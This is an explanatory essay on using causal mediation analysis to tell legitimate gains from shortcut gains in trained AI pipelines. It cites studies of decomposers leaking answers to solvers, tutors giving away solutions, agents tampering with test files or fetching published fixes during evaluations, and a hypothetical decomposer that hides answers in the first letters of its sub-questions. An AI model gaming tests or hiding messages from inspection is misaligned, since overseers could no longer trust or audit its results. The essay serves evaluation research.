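# Separating legitimate from shortcut gains in AI pipelines

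## Pipelines, roles and the causal language needed to divide a gain

An AI pipeline splits a task among several components. Each component is one call to a language model, or one tool, with its own inputs and outputs and a job that the designer gave it. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained a pipeline to answer questions and found that 86% of its gain in accuracy disappeared when they restricted one component to its job.

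An evaluator who wants to know what training achieved has to divide the gain. Some of it may come from components doing their jobs better, and the rest from one component doing another's job or passing it the answer.

### A decomposer and a solver

Engineers usually describe a pipeline as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. In *Optimas* (2025), a method for tuning pipelines, each point is a component, and an arrow means one component's output becomes another's input. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, describes pipelines in much the same way and gives each component its own adjustable parameters. Researchers usually call a pipeline a "compound AI system", and some papers call a component a "module".

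The pipeline behind the 86% figure has two components. The decomposer, a language model with 7 billion parameters, receives text passages and a question that takes several steps to answer, and writes two to four simpler sub-questions. The solver, a model with half a billion parameters, answers these sub-questions in order and returns the final answer.

The decomposer is also instructed to refer to earlier answers by number, never by name. Asked for the population of the country where Mount Everest stands, it may write "What is the population of #1?" but not "What is the population of Nepal?" A component's role consists of its job and the limits on what it may pass on.

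One breach occurred on a test question about which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer's first sub-question, where Imperial, Texas, is, was proper. Its next sub-question was which counties lie near Pecos County, Texas. The decomposer had copied the county's name from the passages, so the solver no longer needed its own answer to the first step.

Cao and colleagues argue that when the decomposer does the work itself, it defeats the designer's purpose in splitting the task, even if the final answer is right. Little work is left to spread across parallel solvers or hand to cheaper ones, and nobody can check the reasoning step by step.

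### What training on the final answer rewards

The terminal score is the accuracy or reward that a grader computes from the pipeline's final answer alone. The gain is the terminal score after training minus the score before training, on the same test items. End-to-end training adjusts the components together to raise the terminal score.

Cao and colleagues used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, with four attempts at each question. A grader marks the final answer of each attempt, and the attempt's score is that mark minus a baseline drawn from the group. Training then makes the text of better attempts more likely and that of worse ones less likely.

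Suppose that in three attempts the decomposer splits the question properly and the small solver gets it wrong each time. In the fourth, the decomposer writes the answer into a sub-question and the solver copies it. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and the baseline is the group average, then the baseline is 0.25. The attempt with the leak gets +0.75 and each proper decomposition gets −0.25. Although the grader scored every answer correctly, training has pushed the decomposer towards leaking answers and away from splitting questions properly.

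*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model that hands subtasks to subagents, points out that the final answer can be right even if some subagents performed badly, and wrong even if some performed well. Partly for that reason, the model's developers froze the subagents during training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, instead trained both the delegating and subagent roles, and used another model as a judge to label each subagent's report. The judge still marked about 10% of reports in their best system as harmful, meaning materially misleading. These labels record the judge's opinion of how useful each report was and don't measure the report's effect on the answer.

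Two AI tutors can raise a student's solve rate by similar amounts while differing widely in how often they give away the solution. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) paired a tutor model with a student model and rewarded the tutor when the student could solve the problem after their conversation. The untrained tutor raised the student's solve rate by 11.3 percentage points and gave away the solution in 29.3% of dialogues. After training on the student's success alone, it raised the solve rate by 36.2 points and gave away the solution in 89.5% of dialogues. GPT-4o, without this training, raised the solve rate by 33.1 points and gave away the solution in 35.2%.

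An obvious fix is to improve the exam. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tested the student on a fresh variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor wrote, so telling the student the answer no longer helped. Yet a tutor trained without an explicit rule against it still gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, and its measured gain was the same as that of a tutor trained with the rule. Their explanation is that training doesn't remove a behaviour that carries no penalty.

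That result also shows why a leak rate, which measures how often a component breaks its role, should not be read as the share of the gain that depends on those breaches. The exam hid the tutor's words, so the leaks could have contributed only where the student repeated them in its own turns.

A component can also fail by doing too little. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a planner and a reasoner trained together on final answers. The reasoner came to have much less influence on the next step, and often just summarised or copied the planner. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.0 to 74.4. There was no gain to divide, but such a small drop would hardly have alerted anyone that the reasoner had nearly stopped contributing.

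### How this differs from shortcut learning and reward hacking

Machine-learning researchers have names for several related problems. Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a feature that happens to go with the right answer, such as a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. Underspecification means that many models can reach the same test score while working differently inside. Reward hacking occurs when training exploits a gap between the reward and what the designer wanted.

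Cao and colleagues see their finding as related to all of these, with differences that matter for measurement. The shortcut in their pipeline exists because one of the two components can do the other's job, not because of a misleading pattern in the data. In the usual picture of reward hacking, the grader rewards bad outputs, so a better grader would help. Here the final answer can be correct and the grader sound, so even a checker that verifies every final answer without error would still pass the leaking decomposer.

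This could still be called reward hacking, since the designer wanted a division of labour and the reward didn't include it. Cao and colleagues partly agree, and call it the compositional form of reward hacking. Under either description, inspecting final answers more carefully won't reveal the problem, so an evaluator has to look at what passes between the components.

### Causal graphs, interventions and mediators

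Dividing a gain among routes is a causal problem that epidemiologists and statisticians have worked on for decades. Their basic tool is the causal graph, where an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. The pipeline graph shows only how data flows, while the causal graph adds a variable for training with two settings, before and after.

For the running example, put training on the left. One arrow runs from it to the decomposer and another to the solver, because training can change both. (Cao and colleagues imply that they trained the solver too but never quite state it; the general case has both arrows.) An arrow runs from the decomposer to the message, which is the list of sub-questions. The message and the solver each have an arrow to the final answer, and the final answer has one to the terminal score. That leaves two routes from training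 to the score:

- training → decomposer → message → final answer → score
- training → solver → final answer → score

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. Replacing the decomposer's list with another is an intervention on the message, and loading the old weights into the solver is an intervention on the solver. Comparing past runs that had leaks with those that didn't is not an intervention, and it can mislead. If the decomposer leaks mostly on easy questions, leaking will look more useful than it is.

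A potential outcome is the result that one case would give under a stated setting. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013, first published 2001) writes Y<sub>x</sub>(u) for the value that the outcome Y would take in case u if someone set the cause X to x. Here the case is a test question, X is training and Y is whether the pipeline answers correctly. Each question has one potential outcome with the untrained pipeline and one with the trained pipeline. The gain is the average difference between them, which is the total effect of training. An evaluator can observe both outcomes by running the same question through both versions, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment.

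A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. The message is a mediator between training and the score. The part of training's effect that passes through the message is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. Replacing the untrained solver with the trained one, while keeping the message that the untrained decomposer writes, shows the direct effect, because any change in the score must come from the solver.

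The indirect effect is harder to isolate, because there is no variable we can hold constant to block only the direct route. Pearl's solution is to leave the cause at its old setting and give the mediator the value it would have had under the new one. In the pipeline, this means giving the untrained solver the message that the trained decomposer writes for the same question.

An indirect effect can be legitimate or a shortcut. A trained decomposer may write clearer sub-questions, which is its job, but it may also plant answers in them, which breaks its role. Both changes reach the solver in the same message, so the evaluator has to treat how the message splits the question and what answers it contains as separate mediators. The route through the planted answers is a shortcut path, a causal route from training to the score that depends on a component breaking its role. The route through better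 splitting is a sanctioned path, one on which every component keeps to its role. The route through a better solver is also sanctioned if the solver keeps to its role.

### Three questions inside one phrase

People use "How much of the gain is real?" to ask at least three different questions, and the answers can be far apart. For example, an invented pipeline might score 20% before training and 60% after, a gain of 40 points.

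The attribution question is how much of the trained system's gain comes from the shortcut. To answer it, the evaluator replaces every planted answer in the trained pipeline with the numbered reference that belonged there and reruns the solver. If accuracy falls to 30%, then 30 of the 40 points gained depended on the planted answers.

The retraining question is how much training would have gained without the shortcut. To answer it, the evaluator trains again from the start with leaking blocked. If the retrained pipeline reaches 45%, training gains 25 points without the shortcut, only 15 fewer than with it. That 15-point loss is half the attribution figure, but the two are consistent because the second training run had the chance to learn something else, perhaps how to phrase sub-questions that a weak solver can handle. The loss could also exceed the attribution figure if a clumsy block stopped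 the decomposer from learning its proper job.

The removal question is how far the score falls without a component. If we remove the decomposer and give the solver the original question, accuracy might drop by 50 points to 10%. This loss is larger than the entire gain because removal also takes away the decomposer's legitimate work and whatever it contributed before training.

Epidemiologists encountered the difference between attributing an effect to a pathway and blocking that pathway long ago. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives a typical attribution question: what fraction of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks runs through a pathway that doesn't involve high blood pressure? Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, warn that even if half of an effect runs through an intermediate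 variable, blocking it wouldn't necessarily prevent half of the outcomes.

Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works only alongside aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at the patient's untreated level, which is none, but it helps if aspirin is fixed at a working dose. The right measure of the effect depends on whether one is explaining what happened or choosing a policy.

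Some medical studies report both a "proportion mediated" and a "proportion eliminated". In the HIV treatment study *Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy*, the first is the share of an effect that runs through drug resistance, and the second is the share that would disappear if doctors dealt with the resistance. Retraining goes further than either measure because it reruns the process that produced the components.

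Removal figures are common because they are easy to get. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that switches components on and off and compares the scores. On its test pipeline, the gap between a small model and a large one was widest with document retrieval switched off, so the effect of removing retrieval on the score depended on which model the pipeline used.

Wu and colleagues tested their system with and without its subagents, before and after training. On a web-research benchmark, the base model scored 58.0% with subagents and 59.0% without them, while the trained model scored 73.5% with them and 66.5% without. Training raised the score with subagents by 15.5 points, and removing the subagents from the trained system loses 7 of those points. This is good evidence that the trained system makes better use of its subagents, but it is no evidence about whether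 each subagent kept to its role, because removing one that raised the score by breaking its role would also lower the score.

The 86% figure comes from training the pipeline a second time with a penalty for departing from the role, so it is an answer to the retraining question. But Cao and colleagues conclude that "most of the improvement came from the Decomposer doing the Solver's job", which is a claim about attribution. They may well be right about their pipeline, but in the invented pipeline the same inference would have put the shortcut's share at 15 points when it was 30.

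## Deciding which paths are sanctioned

The 86% figure from Cao and colleagues, like every number in the invented example, depends on a rule someone chose for what the decomposer may write. A causal graph doesn't contain that rule. The arrow from the message to the final answer looks the same whether the message holds a well-split question or a planted county name. Two evaluators with different rules can therefore get different shortcut shares from identical runs.

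### Path labels in fairness research

Researchers who study discrimination have long had to label paths as acceptable or unacceptable. One of their standard examples is admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women were admitted at a lower overall rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department, their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. Gender could affect the decision directly or through the choice of department, so whether admissions were discriminatory depends on whether the path through department choice is acceptable.

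Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call department choice a resolving variable, meaning one that the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A proxy variable is a stand-in for the attribute, such as a name, that the analyst thinks should not affect the decision. These labels can't establish whether there is discrimination without a causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues built two causal models that produce exactly the same statistics, and when they marked the same variable as resolving in both, one model discriminated and the other didn't.

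The mathematics does not determine which paths are sanctioned. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines path-specific fairness relative to a set of paths the analyst chooses, and the method in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) works with any such set if the effects can be estimated from the data. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes this choice as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls".

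*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives an example where the same graph needs different labels for different jobs. A fitness test may be reasonable for a construction job but not for an accounting job, so the path from gender through the test result to the hiring decision is acceptable for the first job and discriminatory for the second.

Whether a path is sanctioned can depend on what the pipeline is for. Suppose the solver looks up its answers in a database that a company updates daily, and the decomposer bypasses the database by copying a name out of older passages. This is a serious breach if the company needs current answers, but it may not mind if it only wants quick answers to trivia questions.

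Kilbertus and colleagues call judging every path separately "tedious in practice", so they label variables instead, and each path gets its status from the variables it passes through. An evaluator can do the same with a message by permitting changes in how it splits the question and forbidding changes in which answers it contains.

The evaluator has some advantages over the fairness researcher, who often has to guess the causal graph and can't run an experiment that changes someone's race. Whoever built a pipeline knows how its parts connect and can rerun it at will. But the evaluator needs a precise rule to define a planted answer as a variable, because it appears in the same sentence as a legitimate sub-question rather than in its own column of the data, as department choice does.

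### A rule for the decomposer

Cao and colleagues' prompt words the decomposer's prohibition this way: "do not write the answer entity from the passages; use #N instead".

That rule is almost precise enough to use as a test, but "the answer entity" could mean the final answer or the answer to any step. The bad example in the prompt names Nepal, which is only a step towards a population figure, so the prohibition seems to cover every step. Cao and colleagues, however, define a leak in their main text as a sub-question containing the "gold-answer entity", which most readers would take to mean the final answer. Yet their worked example counts Pecos County as a violation, although the final answer to that question is Crockett County. A checker that searched only for "Crockett County" would have passed every sub-question in the example.

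A stricter rule avoids the ambiguity: *a sub-question may include a person, place, date or number only if it appears in the original question, and must refer to anything else by number.* A program can check this by listing the names in each sub-question and comparing them with the original. The check doesn't require the right answer, so it also catches planted names that are wrong.

For the question "What is the population of the country where Mount Everest is located?", the rule gives these results:

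| Sub-question | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What is the population of #1? | Permitted | The solver has to use its own earlier answer |
| What is the population of Nepal? | Breach | Names a step towards the answer |
| What is the population of China? | Breach | The mountain is on the border, so the answer key may not list this name, but the decomposer still did the solver's step |
| What is the population of the country whose capital is Kathmandu? | Breach | Never names Nepal, but "Kathmandu" isn't in the question |
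| What is the population of the country whose flag isn't a rectangle? | Breach that the program misses | Identifies Nepal without any name |
| In which Asian country is Mount Everest? | Borderline | Narrows the search without answering |

The borderline case occurs in real output. In the Pecos County example, the decomposer's first sub-question was "Where is Imperial, Texas located?", but the original question mentions only Imperial. Cao and colleagues didn't count the added "Texas" as a breach. It is one under the strict rule, but a designer might welcome it because California also has an Imperial. A looser rule could reasonably allow details that only identify something the question already names. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator chooses it before counting leaks and reports how much the leak rate changes under the other.

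### Tutors that know the answer

An AI tutor that has the solution to a problem is in much the same position as a decomposer that has read the passages. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) gave tutor models the correct solution to school mathematics problems and told them not to reveal it. A simulated student then tried to extract it. The most effective of six kinds of pressure succeeded in 74% of dialogues, averaged across models. Instructing a component to keep to a role therefore doesn't guarantee that it will.

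Zhao and colleagues' leak test shows how to handle cases that a program can't judge alone. A program first flags every turn that contains the digits of the answer, and a language model then checks whether the turn really gives the answer away. They rewrote the model's instructions until it agreed well with two human annotators. For tutor turns, agreement reached 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though they measured it on only 30 examples. Like a search for "Crockett County", the test misses a tutor that works through everything except the last multiplication, because that tutor hasn't revealed the final answer.

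Zhao and colleagues also recorded whether the tutor or the student produced the answer first. Simulated students often solved the problem themselves, even when told to extract the answer from the tutor. A pipeline evaluator needs the same record, because an answer such as "Nepal" can appear legitimately in the transcript once the solver has worked it out.

### How much can depend on one instruction

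*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing role instructions from teams of agents. Each team had a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all played by the same language model. Each role specified things the agent must do, such as decompose the problem, and things it must not do, such as state a final answer. In the role-free version, all three agents received the same short prompt, while the order of turns, the number of calls and the outside evaluator stayed the same.

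The teams worked on competition mathematics problems, 1,600 for two of the models and 400 for Llama-3.3. Yang and colleagues counted a team as collapsed if all three agents stated their own final answer in the first round.

| Model | Teams collapsed, with roles | Teams collapsed, without roles | Planner answers, with roles | Planner answers, without roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 0% | 97.6% | 0% | 97.9% |
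| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0% | 84.6% | 18.3% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 87.2% | 0% | 88.9% |

In both versions, the executor nearly always stated an answer and the reviewer often did. Most of the change came from the planner, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the division of labour depended on a single prohibition.

That claim is probably too strong. The role-free prompt also ended by asking every agent for its current best answer, so the planner lost a prohibition and gained a request at the same time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the request and say their claim concerns the change rather than the level, but the change reflects the combined effect of both edits. The collapse rate also depends heavily on what counts as "stating an answer". Under their loosest definition, which counts any "therefore" or "= number", between 33% and 89% of teams collapsed even with roles in place.

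Before training their decomposer, Cao and colleagues tested a milder change to its prompt. They kept the job description and removed only the worked example and the prohibition on naming answers. The share of sub-questions that leaked rose from 13% to 21%. This effect is real but limited, so how much one clause matters depends on the task and the rest of the prompt.

A designer can also enforce a role through the format of the messages. Yang and colleagues gave the planner an output form with no field for a final answer, and it stopped stating one. But a model acting as judge still found no division of labour in 7% to 19% of first rounds, because the planner could do the calculation and write it into the plan. Yang and colleagues had expected the form to stop the planner from computing, and had preregistered a test of this. When the test failed, they switched to testing whether the planner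 stated an answer.

*Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026) goes further in making roles checkable. Its system describes each role on a structured card and rejects any edit to the team that breaks one of five conditions. These conditions cover required skills, compatible messages, validation, a single final decision-maker and the format of the answer. They are useful, but none restricts what a message may reveal, so a decomposer that leaked every answer in the right format could satisfy all five.

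### Paths nobody drew

Role rules cover the messages a designer thought about, but a component with tools can also reach the answer by routes the designer didn't foresee. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, looked for such routes in its old evaluation logs. An AI tool searched the transcripts, and people checked each successful case it found.

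Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report the share of logs in which a model succeeded by cheating, as lower bounds:

- In hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark, models found walkthroughs or the secret string online (0.3%).
- In SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix old bugs in real software, models looked up newer versions of the code (0.1%) or tampered with checks to pass the tests (0.2%).
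- In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where the task is to exploit a particular vulnerability, models crashed the server by overloading it instead (4.8%).

Some routes came from the evaluators' mistakes. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes a configuration file that accidentally contained a solution. It also reports that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For example, models edited test files, but the grader restored the originals before marking. The logs date from 2025 or earlier and cover models such as o3 and GPT-5, so the percentages shouldn't be read as rates for current agents. The logs also come from single agents, not trained pipelines, though any component with internet access or a command line has similar routes available.

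Cutting off such a route isn't always possible. CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software the task needed. The same connection carried both the software and the published fix, so the rule has to cover what a component fetches as well as whether it can connect.

NIST's *Background* counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the prompt forbade or what the model understood. That makes sense for measurement, because copying a published fix is no evidence that a model can fix a new bug. However, people can still disagree afterwards about what the evaluator intended.

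A default written in advance reduces that room, and Kilbertus and colleagues describe two. The "skeptic" view treats every path as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it, while the "benevolent" view allows every path unless it runs through a proxy. In a pipeline, the benevolent default would sanction the use of an online walkthrough until somebody forbade it. The skeptical default would count even a clearer phrasing of sub-questions as a shortcut if nobody had listed it as sanctioned.

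A sensible compromise is to be sceptical about where a component gets its information but lenient about how it uses permitted information. If a path is still hard to classify, the evaluator can calculate the shortcut share with and without it.

### Declaring the path before the experiment

It is easy to invent a respectable explanation for a gain after seeing it. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system that guards against this when testing changes to the recommendation models of Kuaishou, a video app. Before each experiment, an AI agent must declare the change, how it should cause an improvement, step by step, and measurements that would show whether each step was working. The system then checks that the new code matches the declaration and logs every measurement.

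After training, a reviewing agent marks each link as verified, broken or unclear. A simple program then records the gain only if every link is verified.

One experiment added a small gate to the model that multiplies its input x by tanh(V<sub>0</sub>x), where V<sub>0</sub> is a set of learned weights. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, rose by 0.0003. But according to the logs, the gate's activation stayed near zero throughout training. The starting weights made V<sub>0</sub>x and therefore the gate's output almost zero, which prevented the gate from learning. The gain didn't come from the declared mechanism, so the system didn't record it.

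The next version used x(1 + tanh(V<sub>0</sub>x)), which passes x through unchanged when V<sub>0</sub>x is near zero. AUC then rose by 0.0022, with every link verified.

This is one favourable example, and *AgentX* doesn't use it to show how often the check rejects real gains. The check also can't establish that the gate caused the gain, which could have come from somewhere else even if the gate was active. Testing whether it did would take an intervention, such as switching the gate off in the trained model.

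A declared causal chain also needs a label for whether it is sanctioned, because a shortcut such as "the decomposer names the answer and the solver copies it" would pass at every link. A better declaration would be that training the decomposer makes its sub-questions clearer, so the solver answers more of them correctly. The solver's success rate isn't enough to verify this, because planted answers raise it too. The declared measurements would also have to include how often the decomposer breaks its rule.

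### When a shortcut is simply good optimisation

Many engineers would object to separating legitimate gains from shortcut gains. They would argue that the designer's division of the task was a guess, that training found one that works better, and that users want correct answers, so there is no reason to call the new division a shortcut.

Some evidence supports their view. In the study by Yang and colleagues, removing the roles didn't lower the accuracy of the first submitted answer, and for gpt-oss-120b accuracy rose by 5 percentage points. Cao and colleagues' leaking pipeline answered 55% of questions correctly, against 30% for the version held to its role, so someone who only wants answers would choose the leaking one.

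Cao and colleagues' best reply concerns information that changes. They also trained a pipeline whose reader was supposed to answer from retrieved passages but came to rely on its memory instead. On ordinary questions, this reader was right about 7 percentage points more often than a reader held to the passages, but when they altered the passages to imply the opposite answer, it was right 28 points less often. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the reader held to the passages is the better choice once about one question in five concerns a fact that has changed since training. The true threshold could be higher, because the calculation assumes that the system finds the updated passage.

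Cao and colleagues make a fair point about cheaper solvers, because if the large decomposer does the hard part, handing the rest to a small solver saves little. Their point about running solvers in parallel is weaker for chained questions. A solver can't start on "What is the population of #1?" until it has the answer to the previous sub-question, but it can answer "What is the population of Nepal?" immediately. They also suggest that a shortcut may not transfer to a new solver, which is plausible for some shortcuts, but almost any solver can copy a planted answer.

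Auditability matters if somebody reads the intermediate steps. A reviewer who sees three sub-questions and three answers may believe the solver worked through the problem, when the decomposer had already solved it and left no record of how. In a low-stakes product where nobody checks the steps, this does no harm.

The objection fails for some systems. A tutor that gives away the answer has failed to teach, however many problems the student then gets right. If an agent looks up a published bug fix, the test no longer measures whether it can fix bugs.

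The objection holds when the designer split the task only to raise accuracy, the system will face the same kind of questions and sources as in the test, and nobody needs to inspect or replace the components separately. The evaluator should then change the role and label the path as sanctioned, before anyone calculates the shares or at least openly. Nabi and Shpitser criticise other researchers for "redefining success" by deleting paths from a causal graph to make an effect easier to estimate, and an evaluator who relabels a path because its share looks embarrassing is doing much the same.

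If the designer accepts the shortcut and allows the decomposer to answer the question, the solver might no longer be useful. The designer should then test whether the decomposer does just as well alone.

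## Defining how much of a gain each path carries

Once an evaluator has labelled planted answers as a shortcut, the next step is to work out how much of the gain they account for. Two sensible methods can give different results, even with the same pipeline and test questions.

Like the earlier invented pipeline, this one scores 0.20 before training and 0.60 after, but the scores in between are different. Training changes only the decomposer, which learns to split questions better and to plant more answers. The evaluator can measure the score with either change alone by editing the sub-questions and rerunning the solver.

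| Sub-questions given to the solver | Score |
|---|---|
| As before training | 0.20 |
| Better splitting only | 0.40 |
| Planted answers only | 0.50 |
| Both, as after training | 0.60 |

Adding the planted answers to the untrained pipeline raises the score by 0.30, which is 75% of the 0.40 gain. Removing them from the trained pipeline lowers the score by 0.20, which is 50% of the gain. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the effect of the planted answers without training, and the second measures their effect with training.

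### The effects in symbols and in words

Y(a, b) is the average score on the test questions, where b is the setting of the mediator of interest, the planted answers, and a is the setting of everything else that training changed. A 0 means "as before training" and a 1 means "as after training", so Y(1, 0) = 0.40 is the score with better splitting but without the new planted answers.

| Effect | Formula | In words | Example |
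|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | The whole gain | 0.40 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | The rise from adding only the planted answers to the untrained pipeline | 0.30 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | The loss from removing only the planted answers from the trained pipeline | 0.20 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | The rise from adding everything except the planted answers | 0.20 |
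| Total direct effect | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | The loss from removing everything except the planted answers | 0.10 |

The direct effects here are those of better splitting. If the evaluator had chosen splitting as the mediator, the labels would swap.

An effect is called pure when everything else is held as it was before training, and total when everything else is held as it is after training. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, trace these names to work by Robins and Greenland in epidemiology.

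Y(1,0) is short for E[Y(1, M(0))], where E is the average over questions and M(0) is the mediator's value on that same question before training. So the evaluator has to restore what the untrained decomposer wrote for each question, and can't use a typical message for all of them.

### One name for two effects

Many papers report a "natural indirect effect", but they don't all define it the same way. Pearl's formula is the pure indirect effect. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) uses the same name for E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a′))], which is the total indirect effect. Steen and Vansteelandt also use the total version, even though they describe it as Pearl's terminology. A reader told only the "natural indirect effect" of the planted answers couldn't tell whether their share was 75% or 50%.

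Pearl objects to the total version in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014) because it describes a change from the new setting back to the old one, while the total and direct effects describe a change from old to new. This makes the indirect and direct effects hard to compare. The objection is fair, but an evaluator deciding whether to remove a shortcut from a trained pipeline wants to know about exactly that backward change.

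The terms "pure" and "total" avoid the ambiguity of "natural", and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses them for both direct and indirect effects. Abbreviations are just as ambiguous. "PIE" stands for pure indirect effect in some papers and pathway interaction effect in at least one, so the formula is worth checking every time.

### How the effects add up

The pure effect of one path plus the total effect of the other always equals the gain. To see why, go from the untrained pipeline to the trained one in two steps, adding the planted answers and then the better splitting:

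Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)]

0.40 = 0.30 + 0.10

The score Y(0,1) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out whatever its value. If the better splitting comes first, the intermediate score is Y(1,0) instead, and 0.40 = 0.20 + 0.20. The change that comes first gets credit for its pure effect, and the other gets credit for its total effect.

Two pure effects don't generally add up to the gain. In the example they come to 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, which is 0.10 more than the pipeline gained. The interaction is the gain minus both pure effects:

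Interaction = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] − [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

= Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

= 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.50 + 0.20 = −0.10

Regrouping the same four terms gives [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] − [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)], which is the total effect of the planted answers minus their pure effect. The interaction is therefore how much the value of the planted answers changes when the splitting improves. Here that value drops from 0.30 to 0.20. Similarly, the value of better splitting drops from 0.20 to 0.10 when the answers are planted.

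### Negative interaction: either path would do

Suppose the test has 100 questions, neither change ever turns a right answer wrong, and no question needs both changes. The four scores then fix how many questions there are of each kind:

- 20 that the pipeline answered correctly before training
- 10 that only better splitting fixes
- 20 that only planted answers fix
- 10 that either change fixes by itself
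- 40 that stay wrong

Either change alone would fix 10 of the questions. The pure effect of the planted answers includes these 10, because adding the answers to the untrained pipeline fixes them. The total effect leaves them out, because the trained pipeline still gets them right when the answers are removed. They account for the whole difference between the pure effect of 75% and the total effect of 50%.

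The interaction is an average, so opposite effects on different questions can cancel out. The same four scores would result if either change alone was enough to fix 15 questions and another 5 needed both. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by keeping each question's result from all four runs.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found a large negative interaction inside a single language model, GPT-2 small. They studied its attention heads, small units that move information between words, on a task where the model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. The outcome was how strongly the model preferred the correct name.

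Their method, activation patching, copies one head's output from one run of the model into another. Copying a certain head's output from a normal run into a run with altered names raised the preference by 2.575, the largest pure effect of any head. Copying that head's altered output into the normal run lowered the preference by only 0.294. The interaction, which is the second effect minus the first, was −2.281. The head ranked first by pure effect but twelfth by total effect.

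A negative interaction shows that the rest of the system reduces a component's effect, but finding out which part is responsible takes further experiments. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested four heads that also had negative interactions and seemed to be backups, ready to take over from the main group. Switching off the main group made almost no difference to the effect of three of them.

### Positive interaction: each path needs the other

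*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a textbook example of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins affects the disease alone, so the pure direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

A pipeline could do the same if training changed the solver as well. For example, the decomposer might learn to hide the answer in the first letters of its sub-questions, and the solver might learn to read it. If training either one alone leaves the score at 0.20 but training both raises it to 0.60, each pure effect is zero and each total effect is 0.40. An evaluator who tested the hidden answers only on the untrained solver would conclude that they were harmless, although removing them from the trained pipeline would eliminate the entire gain.

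Pearl's 2014 paper has a milder example with invented figures. A training programme raises the share of students who pass an exam by 46 percentage points, and it also encourages them to do more homework. If students do the extra homework without the programme, the pass rate rises by 3.5 points, about 8% of the gain. If they take the programme but do only as much homework as before, the gain shrinks by 14 points, about 30%. Pearl describes the 8% as the part that mediation *explains*, because extra homework is sufficient to produce it, and the 30% as the part *owed to* mediation, because it wouldn't have happened without the extra homework.

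### When the difference is small

Pure and total effects are equal when the interaction is zero. This happens if one of the two changes has no effect on the components, or if their effects are additive.

*When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026) studied chatbots with long-term memory, where a wrong answer can cause later errors if the system stores it or the user bases the next question on it. Correcting the questions reduced the remaining error by 27.5%, correcting the memory reduced it by 70.2%, and correcting both reduced it by 98.3%. The separate reductions add up to 97.7%, so it would hardly matter which repair was credited with the other 0.6 percentage points.

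Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared rankings of attention heads by pure and total effect. For a grammar task in which the two prompts differed by one word, the rankings in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996. For the task with two names, where the prompts differed more, the correlation in a larger version of GPT-2 was only 0.15.

They also prove that when the output varies smoothly, the interaction can't exceed the size of the change in the component times the size of the change in everything else times a measure of how sharply the output curves. This suggests that light training produces small interactions. But a terminal score based on right and wrong answers isn't smooth, because changing one word in a sub-question can flip the answer, so an evaluator still has to measure the interaction.

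### Why arithmetic can't assign the interaction

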